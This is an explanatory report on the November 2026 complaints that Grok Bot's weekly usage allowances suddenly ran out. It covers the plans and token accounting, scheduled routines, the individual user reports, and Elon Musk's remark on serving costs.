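# Grok Bot's weekly usage limits in November 2026: reports of overnight jumps to 100%

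## What Grok Bot is and how it was sold

Grok Bot is the AI agent of SpaceXSI, the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Its paid plans include a weekly usage allowance. Over the weekend of 31 October and 1 November 2026, subscribers complained that this allowance had suddenly run out. Some said their usage had jumped to 100% overnight. *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that others who normally never reached the limit now did so without heavy use. Musk told one user that Grok Bot had cost too much to serve for the revenue it earned, but he gave no figures. It remained unclear whether the jumps came from a lower limit, a new way of counting usage, or a faulty meter.

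### The company and its names

The press has used several names for the business behind Grok Bot. Musk founded it in 2023 as xAI. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, and it became SpaceXAI on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026). Some time after 11 August, when the company still called itself SpaceXAI, it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) used that name on 15 October and identified the unit as the former xAI. TechSpot still used "xAI" in a headline on 2 November. The business also owns the social network X, which is why its AI plans include paid X features.

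Cursor is a code editor with AI agents that write software. SpaceX bought it and had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026, though the plans and help pages from the time of the complaints use the old name. Cursor is relevant here mostly because of billing. On the older plans, Grok Bot runs on Cursor accounts. A person who subscribed through Grok or X links that subscription to a Cursor account, and Cursor's billing system tracks their usage. Grok Bot users who don't code may therefore have to look in Cursor's help pages for the rules on Grok Bot.

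### From one request to many model calls

A simple chatbot runs its language model once for each message and shows the answer. An agent keeps working on a job until it is finished or the agent needs a decision from the user. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), described agents ("Bots") that share a computer in the cloud and sign in to the user's own apps, including ones that offer no proper connection for outside software. One example was an agent that processes invoices as they arrive in Gmail.

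To do that, the agent has to open the inbox, find the invoice, read it, sign in to an accounting program, fill in the fields and check the result. At each step, the software sends the model a description of the task's current state, the model picks the next action, the cloud computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Each round is a separate model call, so one sentence from the user can trigger dozens of calls.

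Companies measure the work in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. They count both the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Calls tend to get longer as a job proceeds because the model works only from the text it is given, so the software resends the history each time. In an invented example, the first call contains 5,000 tokens of instructions and request, and each later call contains 1,000 more than the one before. A job of 20 calls then puts 290,000 tokens through the model, compared with 5,000 for a single chatbot answer from the same starting text. A job of 40 calls puts through 980,000, more than three times as many for twice the calls. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has already processed, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

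In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a Cursor forum thread about making the allowance last, one user advised starting a new conversation for each task, saying that a long session is "far pricier per turn" than a new one for the same work.

Several of the features that SpaceXAI advertised further increase the number of calls. Users can run many Bots in parallel, with one managing the others, and the Bots send and read each other's messages. A user can also demonstrate a task once and have the agent save it as a routine, which can then run on a schedule without a new message from the user. According to the forum reply, a routine set to run every few minutes fires about 100 times a day. That estimate is, if anything, low, since a routine that runs every five minutes fires 288 times a day.

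The company also presented the agent as "proactive", picking up work before the user asks. This complicates complaints that usage rose while nothing was going on. The agent may have been working while the subscriber was away from the computer, so a jump in usage is strange only if the agent was also idle.

### Allowance, meter and reset

The weekly allowance is the amount of use a plan includes each week. According to Cursor's *Plans and billing*, subscribers on the older plans who use it up can pay extra for "on-demand" usage if their account has this option switched on. Otherwise the agent stops until the next week begins.

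A meter shows subscribers the percentage of their weekly allowance they have used. The person who started the *Grok Bot Ultra users* thread had reached 99% in three days, leaving 1% for the other four. The percentage rises when the agent does more work, but also when the company counts the same work at a higher rate or shrinks the allowance. Subscribers cannot tell from the percentage alone which of these has happened.

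A reset returns the meter to zero. This normally happens once a week on a set date, but the company can also grant a reset early. The user Musk replied to on 1 November had asked for an early reset after running out four days before the scheduled one. Subscribers can also earn a reset by inviting a friend to Grok Bot.

### From beta to 800,000 users

Grok Bot started as an internal prototype. SpaceXAI launched it in beta on 11 August 2026, on desktop and iOS, for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy (an upper tier of the Grok chatbot subscription), Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Large companies could join a waiting list.

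The restriction to upper tiers lasted ten days. On 21 August, SpaceXAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the standard Cursor Teams plan (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026). The jobs it suggested to the new users included a "digital declutterer" that audits email, files and paid subscriptions around the clock. Access later spread to cheaper plans. Cursor also lists Cursor Pro, the basic SuperGrok plan and X Premium+, the top tier of X's own subscription, as including the agent.

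On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October, the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice the September number, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shotwell called businesses the fastest-growing category, with uses in IT, sales, marketing and engineering. Musk said on the same call that people were using the agent more per week as it improved. For scale, Meta's rival agent Muse had drawn 10 million users since its launch on 8 September, though that figure is a total, not a count of paid weekly users.

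SpaceXAI had added Grok Bot to plans that people already held, so Shotwell's number doesn't measure revenue. A programmer who had subscribed to Cursor Ultra before the launch could become a paid weekly user of Grok Bot without paying anything more. If the number of users doubled in a month and each of them also used the agent more, total use more than doubled. Osmonbekov notes that heavier use raises SpaceX's costs without necessarily bringing in more money.

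### The X Subscription and the plans it left in place

On 12 October the company combined its products into a single set of plans, presented in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). One payment now covered Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium. TechSpot reported that Grok Bot begins at the Premium tier. The ratios in the fourth column follow from the company's prices and multiples.

| Plan | Price per month | Included usage | Usage per dollar (Plus = 1) | Grok Bot |
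|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – | No |
| Plus | $8 | Base | 1.0 | No |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | 1.07 | Yes |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | 1.2 | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | 2.0 | Yes |

Almost all of the volume discount comes with the top plan, Ultra, which costs twice as much as Super but includes more than three times the usage. Subscribers who use their full allowance pay half as much per unit on Ultra as on Plus. Those who keep several agents running are presumably the most likely to use it all.

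The multiples in the announcement's price table are all relative to the Plus allowance, which the table lists only as "Base", with no token count or dollar value. If the company halved that base, a Premium subscriber's allowance would also halve, but every multiple in the table would still be correct because Premium would still include four times as much as Plus.

New customers could buy the plans from 12 October. Existing subscribers to SuperGrok, Cursor or X Premium got the option in stages to switch through their billing settings, with a partial refund for the old plan, or they could keep the plan they had. Cursor calls these older subscriptions legacy plans. When the complaints began, 19 days after the new plans went on sale, a Grok Bot subscriber could be on either a legacy plan or a new one.

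A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?* explained that on a legacy plan Grok Bot has its own weekly limit, separate from the subscriber's other use of Cursor. On The X Subscription, Grok Bot shares a usage pool with Cursor and the Grok apps. Legacy subscribers had no firmer figures than new customers did. For the old individual Cursor plans, Cursor's *Plans and billing* lists "weekly usage" for Pro, "generous weekly usage" for Pro+ and the highest usage for Ultra.

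TechSpot dates Shotwell's figure of 800,000 users to early October, before the new plans existed, so those users were on what are now legacy plans. Presumably some had switched by the end of the month and others had not. Two users who both reported a jump to 100% may have been looking at different meters, so a complaint that doesn't name the plan is hard to interpret.

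## How the weekly allowance is counted

On both legacy plans and The X Subscription, usage depends much more on the work the agent does than on the number of messages a subscriber sends. A Cursor staff member replying in *Grok Bot Ultra users* said that tools, browser use, subagents (helper agents that a Bot starts for part of a job) and re-reading the conversation at every turn all use up the allowance.

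### From a message to the meter

A message starts a turn, which lasts until the Bot has answered or needs something from the user. The company's servers pick the model, and subscribers can't choose it. The model can change from one request to the next, according to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, a help page that SpaceXSI keeps on its old web domain and last updated on 12 November. The servers may pick one of SpaceXSI's own models or another provider's.

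The job then takes a series of model calls, and the amount of text the model reads in them depends on the tool. A Bot that works through a website takes a screenshot, clicks, takes another screenshot to check that the click worked, and tries again if it didn't. A connector, which links the Bot directly to an app such as Gmail, can replace all these steps with one call. *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, an independent guide by Copes, recommends connectors partly because they use less of the allowance.

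Subagents make their own model calls, which also count against the weekly allowance, as Cursor staff explained in the forum thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*. When a Bot on a legacy plan hands coding work to a Cursor agent, that agent runs in the subscriber's own Cursor account and counts against the Cursor plan, according to the staff reply to HarryMunro in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*. Only the conversation with the Bot then uses the Grok Bot allowance. On The X Subscription, which has a shared pool, handing work to a Cursor agent doesn't draw on a separate allowance.

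SpaceXSI has not published the formula the billing system uses to turn all this into a percentage. Presumably the system gives each kind of token a price, adds up the week's total and divides it by the plan's allowance. If so, the percentage can rise without any new work when the allowance shrinks. A subscriber who downgrades a linked SuperGrok plan gets the smaller allowance within 24 hours, and Cursor still counts everything used earlier in the week. If the new allowance were half the old one, a meter at 50% would go to 100%.

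### Known prices, unknown total

The company publishes token prices but not the size of any plan's allowance. For Grok 4.7, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists $2 per million tokens of new input and $6 per million tokens of output. A cache read, in which the model reads earlier text again from a stored copy, costs $0.50 per million. Prices double in Fast mode or when the input exceeds 256,000 tokens, and triple when both apply. These are the prices for extra usage beyond the weekly pool, but Cursor's *Usage-based charges* says the same rates apply to included usage.

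Grok Bot may not follow this table exactly. The Q&A at the end of Cursor's *Models & Pricing* includes the sentence "Usage rates vary by product" but doesn't list the rates. A million tokens might therefore use more of the allowance in Grok Bot than in Cursor. xAI assures users that routing a task to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, doesn't change what they pay per token. It offers no such assurance about Fast mode, and Grok Bot users have found a Fast version of Grok 4.6 in their usage records.

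In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a Cursor Pro user tried to work out the total weekly allowance. The user reported $69.94 of Grok Bot usage on the Cursor dashboard while the meter stood at 35%, which implies about $200 a week. The staff member who replied did not confirm that figure and called the percentage the accurate indicator. The estimate comes from a single account and holds only if the dashboard and the meter count usage the same way.

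### Why long conversations use more

The amount of text grows within one job, as in the earlier invoice example. It also grows from one job to the next if the user keeps giving the Bot jobs in the same conversation.

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, and the model reads the whole conversation once per turn. It reads 2,000 tokens in the first turn, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the fiftieth. The total over 50 turns is 2,000 × (50 × 51 ÷ 2), or 2.55 million tokens. If the user splits the same work into five fresh conversations of ten turns, each uses 2,000 × (10 × 11 ÷ 2), or 110,000 tokens, for a total of 550,000.

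Most of this is repeated text, so the price of cache reads matters a lot. The table applies Grok 4.7's standard input prices to both cases. It leaves out the cost of output, which would add the same amount to each.

| | One conversation of 50 turns | Five conversations of 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Re-read tokens | 2,450,000 | 450,000 |
| Cost if re-reading had no discount | $5.10 | $1.10 |
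| Cost with cache reads at $0.50 per million | $1.43 | $0.43 |

The discount cuts the long conversation's usage by almost three quarters, but the conversation still uses more than three times as much of the allowance as the five short ones for the same amount of new text.

Real agents usually read far more than this because they call the model several times in each turn. With ten calls per turn, the long conversation would put roughly 25 million tokens through the model. However, the software may shorten old text. In *Bug Report*, a forum thread about the Cursor editor, a staff member explained that Cursor's servers summarise and trim old turns in long sessions, which limits how much text is sent to the model. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* also says Bots keep summaries of their work, which lets them remember a role without replaying every message. But staff advice about Grok Bot's allowance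 refers to re-reading the whole history.

A maximum would reduce the extra tokens used by long conversations but not eliminate them. If the software in the example capped the text at 40,000 tokens, the 50 turns would use 1.62 million tokens, still almost three times the total for the short conversations.

### An Ultra allowance used in three days

The best-documented case of fast usage before the November complaints is in the September thread *Grok Bot Ultra users*. The poster had upgraded to Cursor Ultra, then the highest individual Cursor plan. Support checked the account and found that the meter had reached 65% on the first day, 84% on the second and 99% on the third. The poster had noticed the fast start and cut back. Most of the usage came from ordinary Grok Bot work, and a smaller share came from automations.

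The poster's usage export for the second and third days contained about 284 million tokens, roughly 84% of them cache reads. A staff member attributed that share to long-running conversations and recommended starting a fresh conversation for each task, running routines hourly or a few times a day, and giving recurring jobs their own Bot so that they don't add to the main chat. Staff also suggested handing coding work to Cursor's cloud agents and checking the meter before large jobs.

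The advice is sound, but the 84% figure is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because any agent that makes many calls will have a high share of cache reads. In the example above, re-reading accounts for 96% of the tokens in the long conversation, but also 82% in the short ones. The average size of each call would be a better indicator of conversation length, but the poster didn't give it.

The export allows a rough estimate of the cost. At the standard prices Cursor lists for Grok 4.6, which match those for Grok 4.7, the cache reads would cost about $119. The other 45 million tokens would add $91 if they were all new input, and more if some were output. The total is at least $210 for the 34 percentage points the meter rose over those two days, which implies more than $600 for a full week's allowance. The true figure could be quite different, since Grok Bot may have used other models or Fast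 mode, and the poster acknowledged that token counts don't translate directly into the allowance.

Several people in the thread hadn't known they could start a new conversation with an existing Bot. Grok Bot presents each Bot as a teammate with its own chat, so many users had kept writing in the same one. They also disagreed about which plus button opened a new chat. As a workaround, one user created a new group chat with a single Bot for every task.

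Someone with very long chats asked how to clear them. Staff replied that this wasn't necessary, because a chat uses allowance only when the user sends a new message in it. Deleting a chat doesn't change the usage.

### What can run overnight

A Bot can be working even when its chat is idle, since its cloud computer keeps running after the user closes the app or the laptop. Routines can run on a schedule or respond to an event, such as a Slack message, an email to the Bot's own address or a signal from another program. One Bot can also wake another by sending it a message.

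Each run of a routine uses some of the weekly allowance. xAI's *Skills and routines*, last updated on 19 November, warns that an hourly schedule, a short interval or a trigger on a busy Slack channel "can use a week of usage in a day." An hourly routine would do that if each of its 24 daily runs used a little over 4% of the allowance. At the shortest permitted interval of five minutes, each run would need to use about 0.35%.

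Event triggers can fire even more often, up to 200 times an hour for one routine and 300 times an hour for all of a user's routines together. The combined limit allows as many as 2,400 runs over an eight-hour night. A routine that responds to every message in a busy channel could therefore use a lot of allowance on messages that don't need the Bot, so the company tells users to keep triggers narrow.

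Grok Bot has some limits on unattended work. Approval requests from a routine expire after about 30 minutes, so a job that needs permission to send an email, for instance, can't go ahead while the owner sleeps. Grok Bot may also ask whether to keep routines running after the user has been away for a long period, and pause them if nobody answers. The company doesn't say how long that is.

Finding out in the morning what happened overnight is harder than it should be because the app keeps only the 20 most recent run records for each routine. For a routine that runs every five minutes, those cover an hour and 40 minutes. The usage chart is more helpful because it can break down Grok Bot usage by Bot or by source, according to xAI's *Settings and notifications*, last updated on 13 November. Users can also ask a Bot about their usage in a private chat.

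### What happens at 100%

The two billing systems differ both in what fills the meter and in what happens once it is full.

| | Legacy plan | The X Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| What fills the weekly meter | Grok Bot | Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps |
| Other Cursor use on individual Pro, Pro+ and Ultra plans | Two separate monthly pools | The same weekly pool for Cursor's own models |
| What pays for Grok Bot after 100% | Referral or promotional credits, then on-demand usage if the user has enabled it | Prepaid credit |
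| When the user pays for extra usage | Afterwards, on a monthly bill | In advance |
| What happens without credits or paid extra usage | Grok Bot stops until the weekly reset | Grok Bot stops until the weekly reset |
| Spending control | On-demand monthly limit | Monthly limit on additional usage |

A legacy subscriber with no credits and on-demand usage off sees a notice that they have reached their Grok Bot usage limit. If on-demand usage is on, the Bot keeps working. *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* describes how its poster passed 100% without seeing a prominent warning and found the paid usage only later, on the Cursor dashboard. Staff replied that the system was working as intended and passed on the request for a warning.

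In the same thread, staff confirmed that credits are used before on-demand charges begin, although some users had complained since August that their credits drained before the meter was full. A $0 spending limit blocks on-demand charges but doesn't protect credits. The only reliable protection staff could offer at the time was to watch the meter and pause the Bot as usage neared 100%.

The dashboard adds to the confusion by showing Grok Bot alongside other Cursor usage. A user in *Web agents consume both Cursor models and other models spending* found Grok Bot entries under "Cursor Models", one of the two monthly pools. Cursor's automated support called this a display problem and confirmed that the weekly allowance was separate. But a staff reply to snowmead, in *Custom model usage keeps rising when exclusively using Grok or Composer*, listed Grok Bot among the causes of rising usage in the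 other monthly pool, "Other Models". That doesn't fit the rule that Grok Bot has its own allowance, and it makes the dashboard unreliable for working out what has filled the weekly meter.

On The X Subscription, users who reach 100% can wait for the weekly refresh, move to a larger plan or pay with prepaid credit. Auto Top-up, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a chosen amount, is off by default. According to Cursor's *Usage and limits*, credit currently expires 365 days after purchase, while unused weekly allowance doesn't carry over. Under either system, a Bot in the middle of a job can go somewhat past the user's spending limit.

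Users of either system may also have a reset available. By mid-November, the banner shown at the weekly limit included a button to use one. After using a reset, a user must wait before using another.

On The X Subscription, a long coding session or heavy use of Grok's image generator can use up the week's shared pool, so the meter can be full before the Bot has done any work.

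## What subscribers reported

At 20:11 UTC on Sunday 1 November 2026, X user DogecoinNorway asked Musk whether a Grok Bot reset was possible. The user added that many people had run out of usage very quickly that week, according to 송 (2026), in *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”*. The user's own meter had reached 100% four days before the weekly reset. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* quotes the user as writing, "Normally I don't even reach 100%." Musk replied about costs 23 minutes later, and the press reported the story the next day.

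Journalists then collected complaints about different problems. Some subscribers' allowances drained unusually fast over several days. Others saw the meter jump although they hadn't been using the agent. There is also a brief mention of meters that moved both up and down. A subscriber could experience any one of these problems without the others, but much of the coverage treated them as a single cut in usage.

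### The individual reports

TechSpot gathered most of the individual claims. TechCrunch reported the overnight jumps, and Сизов (2026) retold TechCrunch's account in Ukrainian in *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) mentions meters moving up and down.

| Report | Where posted | Change in the meter | Time taken | Was Grok Bot working? | Source |
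|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DogecoinNorway ran out four days early | X, 1 November | To 100% | About three days | Not stated | TechRadar, 송 |
| Users woke to a full meter | X | 50% to 100% | Overnight | Not in use, by their account | Сизов |
| One user's meter filled suddenly | Not stated | 56% to 100% | One hour | Not stated | TechSpot |
| Users who normally stay under the limit reached it | Not stated | To 100% | Not stated | No agents or heavy tasks, by their account | TechSpot |
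| One user said the cap had halved | Not stated | No reading given | Not stated | Not stated | TechSpot |
| One user estimated that Grok Bot now cost three times as much | Reddit | No reading given | Not stated | Not stated | TechSpot |
| Allowances "fluctuated" | Not stated | No reading given | Overnight | Not stated | IBTimes UK |

These readings were reported without plan names, and TechSpot found it unclear whether the change affected only the cheapest plan or all of them. Two faint clues, if both are right, indicate that the trouble affected more than one plan. Musk asked one of the people complaining on X whether a higher plan would be too expensive, so that person presumably wasn't on the top one. The keywords of the IBTimes UK article include "Cursor Ultra subscription", which suggests that at least one complaint involved the highest of the old individual Cursor plans.

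### Allowances that drained faster

DogecoinNorway's report is the most useful one on fast draining because it includes a comparison with earlier weeks. The user's allowance week began around 29 October, and the allowance ran out about three days later, with four days left until the reset. It had previously lasted at least seven days. If the user was doing the same amount of work as before, the meter must have been rising at least 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as fast.

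The user may have been doing more work, since Musk said people were using Grok Bot more each week. Running out four days early had also happened before. In September, when nobody was reporting a general cut, the Ultra subscriber in *Grok Bot Ultra users* reached 99% after three days. But that subscriber had just upgraded and had no normal week on that plan for comparison.

TechSpot's account of people who normally stay under the limit suggests the same thing, but it is harder to interpret. They reportedly reached 100% "even without using AI agents", but Grok Bot is itself an agent. They may have meant that they gave Grok Bot only small jobs, or that they mostly used the ordinary Grok chatbot, which counts toward the same limit only on The X Subscription.

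The two users who estimated the size of the change disagreed. One said the company had halved the weekly allowance, so a job that used to take 10% of it would take 20%. The other said Grok Bot now used the allowance three times as fast, so the same job would take 30%. Both could be right if the change affected plans or kinds of work differently, but not if it was uniform.

Neither user could have read the figure off the meter, so both were presumably judging by how quickly it rose. The Reddit user based the estimate on personal usage, which is hard to compare with an agent because similar requests can take very different amounts of work. A threefold difference would therefore mean little between two jobs but would be hard to dismiss across several weeks of similar work. TechSpot doesn't report whether the user compared individual jobs or weeks of usage.

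Complaints about shrinking Grok limits predate Grok Bot. 송, citing the website Basenor, describes reports from late June that paying SuperGrok subscribers had lower limits than before. Those reports followed a dispute over image and video generation and came more than six weeks before Grok Bot launched, so they shouldn't count as early signs of the November problem.

### Jumps while the agent was idle

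Сизов reports that subscribers woke up over the Halloween weekend to find they had exceeded their weekly limit, although they hadn't used the agent overnight. *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度，马斯克承认：成本难持续* (黄, 2026) describes the same jump from 50% to 100%. Both accounts rely on TechCrunch, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Сизов links to two X posts, by MadnessOfMouth and GregGaskell, and cites the second for the 50% and 100% figures. Each X post's ID encodes the time it was posted. According to the IDs, MadnessOfMouth posted at 22:59 UTC on 1 November and GregGaskell at 02:37 UTC on 2 November. The ID of Musk's reply gives a time of 20:34 UTC, which matches the time in 송's article.

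Both posts therefore came after Musk's reply, one by nearly two and a half hours and the other by six. They could still be accurate, since a person can notice a full meter in the morning and complain about it in the evening. But Musk's reply had drawn about 5.77 million views by 2 November, according to 송, and it gave people who read it a reason to check their meters and interpret whatever they found as a cut. 黄 places the discovery of the jumps before the reply, but these two posts can't confirm that.

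"Not using" Grok Bot may also mean only that the subscriber sent no messages, while routines kept running. At the rate in SpaceXSI's warning, a week's allowance in a day, a routine would use about 33 percentage points during eight hours of sleep. Going from 50% to 100% in that time would require a rate one and a half times as fast. That is possible, but a routine that heavy would normally have been noticed earlier in the week, and a subscriber who had been running it every night would be unlikely to have half the allowance left.

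A new routine, or an existing one that suddenly received far more triggers than usual, is a more likely explanation. The usage chart could show this, but neither TechSpot nor Сизов mentions anyone who checked it.

The rise from 56% to 100% in one hour is a different case, because TechSpot doesn't say that the agent was idle. The Ultra subscriber in September, who was using the agent heavily, took a full day to reach 65%. The November user's meter rose about two-thirds as much in an hour, though possibly on a much smaller allowance. Event triggers could in principle cause such a rise. At the limit of 300 runs an hour across all routines, each run would need to use only about 0.15% of the weekly allowance. Several Bots working in parallel on large jobs might also cause it. Without the user's plan and a list of what was running, it isn't possible to tell whether the meter was wrong.

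These figures may also understate the jumps. If the meter stops at 100%, a jump from 50% to 100% means the system recorded at least half the weekly allowance as used, and perhaps much more.

Subscribers had already suspected the meter in August, when users in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* complained about a falling balance. Cursor staff called it "expected behavior, not a metering error", because usage had spilled over into the users' credits. They said this was why the drain ended when the user stopped the Bot. The same test would have helped in November, because the agent's current work can't explain a meter that keeps rising after the subscriber has paused every Bot and routine.

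### Meters that moved up and down

There is much less evidence that meters fluctuated. IBTimes UK's summary refers to weekly allowances that were "exhausted or fluctuated overnight", but does not give the size or order of the changes. The other press accounts describe only increases.

A usage meter can fall for ordinary reasons, such as a weekly or earned reset. Upgrading to a larger plan presumably also lowers the percentage, since the same usage is a smaller share of the allowance. If reset dates are spread evenly over the week, about one subscriber in seven has a reset on any given night. Some people who checked before bed and again in the morning would therefore have seen a lower number simply because of a reset.

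The usage display can also be wrong. On 10 November the company was investigating a problem in which usage data on grok.com was slow to appear or showed no usage for some users, according to a status notice copied in outages.live's *xAI* (2026). A subscriber at 60% could have seen their usage disappear and then return without any change in the actual amount used. But the notice came nine days after the weekend of the complaints, so it does not establish that a display fault occurred on 31 October. It also does not mention the Cursor dashboard, where many legacy subscribers check their usage.

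### How far the reports can be trusted

The press accounts contain perhaps half a dozen individual claims, some of which may come from the same person. TechSpot and TechRadar write of "many" unhappy users, but neither gives a number. If one in 10,000 of Grok Bot's 800,000 paid weekly users had set off a runaway routine that weekend, 80 people would have found their usage meter unexpectedly full without any change by the company. A handful of posts could therefore appear whether the problem affected almost nobody or nearly everyone.

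The posts also come from people who chose to complain. Subscribers whose meters worked normally had little reason to post, and anyone whose usage unexpectedly fell would probably have kept quiet. A screenshot can show that a meter stood at 100%, but not what the subscriber's Bots had done in the preceding hours.

Some of the reactions quoted in the press are about the price, on which opinion was divided, and don't report anyone's usage. 黄 quotes one person who acknowledged that many were complaining but preferred a reasonable price to a product subsidised by the company's other revenue. Another proposed giving each agent its own computer, email address and phone number and charging businesses $12 an hour for it. A third thought the agent was worth far more than it cost to run, especially to companies willing to pay.

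The reports of faster draining are better supported than those of overnight jumps, mainly because of their timing. DogecoinNorway posted before Musk had said anything about costs, so the complaint can't have been a reaction to his answer. The post described a problem that many people had already noticed that week, and it came from someone who knew what a normal week looked like. At least some subscribers were therefore running out sooner than they were used to by the evening of 1 November. Some meters probably also jumped overnight, since several people described the same thing, but whether the agents were really idle remains uncertain.

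Running the same jobs again after a reset and comparing the two weeks' percentages could have been a better test than reconstructing what happened during one night. DogecoinNorway's allowance was due to reset around 5 November, but the articles by TechSpot, TechRadar, 송, IBTimes UK, 黄 and Сизов had all appeared by 4 November.

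## What Musk and SpaceXSI said

Almost all of the company's comments on the vanished usage came from Musk, in short replies to individual users on X. SpaceX did not respond to Osmonbekov's request for comment. On 2 November, Schock (2026), in *Musk bremst Grok Bot*, reported finding no official notice from the company. According to Schock, Musk also did not mention the issue on his main feed, where he continued to promote the agent, for example as a way to get help buying presents.

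### The statements in order

On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October, before the complaints, Musk told analysts that Grok Bot was growing faster than any product he had ever seen. "We're seeing users use it more per week, not use it less," he said. He also thought the agent might eventually use most of the AI division's computing power.

Twelve days later he was answering people who had run out of usage. His full reply to DogecoinNorway's request for a reset, at 20:34 UTC on 1 November, was: "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." He did not say whether he would grant the reset and gave no figures for costs, revenue or limits. 송, citing the news site Moneycontrol, adds that he did not promise subscribers extra usage.

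About an hour later, at 21:37 UTC according to the post's ID, Musk replied to another person who was complaining. TechSpot reports that he asked whether upgrading to the higher-usage plan would be too expensive. He didn't commit the company to anything by asking, but he was treating a bigger plan as the remedy, which suggests he didn't believe the person's meter was broken.

Musk also reportedly called it a sensible step to lower limits and tell users about it. Neither TechSpot nor Osmonbekov quotes this remark, and its meaning is unclear without the English wording and the post it answered. It would establish a deliberate cut if Musk was describing what the company had just done, but much less if he was agreeing with a user's suggestion about what the company should do.

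The other is a joke. According to 송, the website Basenor reported that Musk answered the same complaints by saying, in effect, that people deserve RAM (computer memory) too. Basenor took this to mean the company was spreading its computing power over more people. 송 found the cost remark in four other outlets and relied on that instead.

### Whether Musk ruled out a glitch

Schock, citing TechCrunch, writes that Musk confirmed the jumps were not a bug. Servan (2026), in *Grok Bot : derrière son succès, une facture qui inquiète SpaceX*, also reports that Musk confirmed the restrictions did not come from a bug. TechRadar says that he "intentionally limited" users' allowances. IBTimes UK, however, reports that Musk cited costs without clarifying whether the problem lay in the limits, the accounting or the display. According to 송, Moneycontrol found that the company had not confirmed any change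 to the limits or to particular plans.

IBTimes UK is right about the wording. Musk's twelve-word reply doesn't refer to a bug, a limit or an allowance, so "confirmed" is too strong a verb for it.

Still, the inference behind it is reasonable. Someone had just told Musk that people were running out unusually fast, and he answered with a reason to give them less. Costs would be irrelevant if a fault had filled the meters. Musk also wrote that the cost "was" too high, which suggests that the company had since done something about it. Osmonbekov's headline uses the present tense, so readers miss this small hint.

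The reply can also be read as a refusal. DogecoinNorway had asked for a reset, and an early reset gives a subscriber a second weekly allowance at no extra charge. A company already losing money on the agent would have good reason to say no. In that case, Musk was explaining why he wouldn't give out more usage, and he didn't say why the first allowance had run out. The past tense fits this reading less well, since "is" would have been more natural, but people don't choose tenses very carefully on X.

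A bigger problem for the "not a bug" reports is that DogecoinNorway did not ask about idle agents. As quoted in the press, the post was about allowances running out too early in the week. Schock treats Musk's answer as a response to a different complaint, the overnight jumps. Musk may have had those reports in mind too, but nothing in the exchange shows it. His answer is decent evidence that the company had tightened the allowance, but very weak evidence that every meter was working properly.

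About 15 hours before Musk's reply, at 05:38 UTC on 1 November (1:38 a.m. on the US east coast), the company posted a notice about "a service degradation affecting our billing and usage dashboard", which Pingoru's *Service Degradation* (2026) copied from the official status page. The notice mentions cursor.com, where many legacy subscribers check their usage. At 06:04 UTC on 31 October, the company had also reported trouble with several services, including automations, cloud agents and Grok Bot, according to Pingoru's *Multiple services degraded* (2026).

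Pingoru captured both notices about five minutes after they appeared, so the copies contain no cause or end time. "Degradation" often means only that pages load slowly or not at all. Schock does not mention the dashboard notice. It doesn't establish that anyone saw a wrong percentage, but it makes it risky to treat a remark about costs as a denial of any technical fault.

### Fixed prices and rising costs

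Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however long the agent works within the weekly allowance, but every model call adds to the company's computing bill.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people pay $30 a month, which brings in $3,000. Eighty of them use $10 worth of computing each, and the other twenty use $100 each. Serving them costs $2,800, so the company makes $200. If everyone uses the agent 25% more, the cost rises to $3,500 and the company loses $500.

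A smaller allowance limits that loss. If the company in the example caps each person at $50 of computing, the twenty heavy users cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, and the total falls to $2,000. The cap doesn't affect the light users, who use only $12.50 each. Work beyond the cap doesn't add to the company's loss, because the agent either stops or runs on usage that the subscriber pays for separately.

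DogecoinNorway did not normally reach 100%, even though only heavy users would be expected to complain in a case like this. If the company did lower the allowance, either the cut was large enough to affect fairly ordinary users or it came just as their own use was growing.

Musk complained about cost "relative to revenue". More paying customers don't by themselves make that ratio worse, because twice as many subscribers with the same habits bring in twice the money and cost twice as much. The ratio gets worse when each person uses more, as Musk said on the earnings call. It also gets worse when people who already pay for another product start using the agent at no extra charge, which the company had encouraged by adding Grok Bot to existing plans.

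Musk did not publish either figure in the ratio. TechSpot cites a June analysis of OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription, which found that full use could amount to $14,000 at the prices OpenAI charges software developers, or 70 times the subscription price. Those prices presumably include a profit margin, so serving such a customer would cost OpenAI less than that, and few subscribers use their full allowance.

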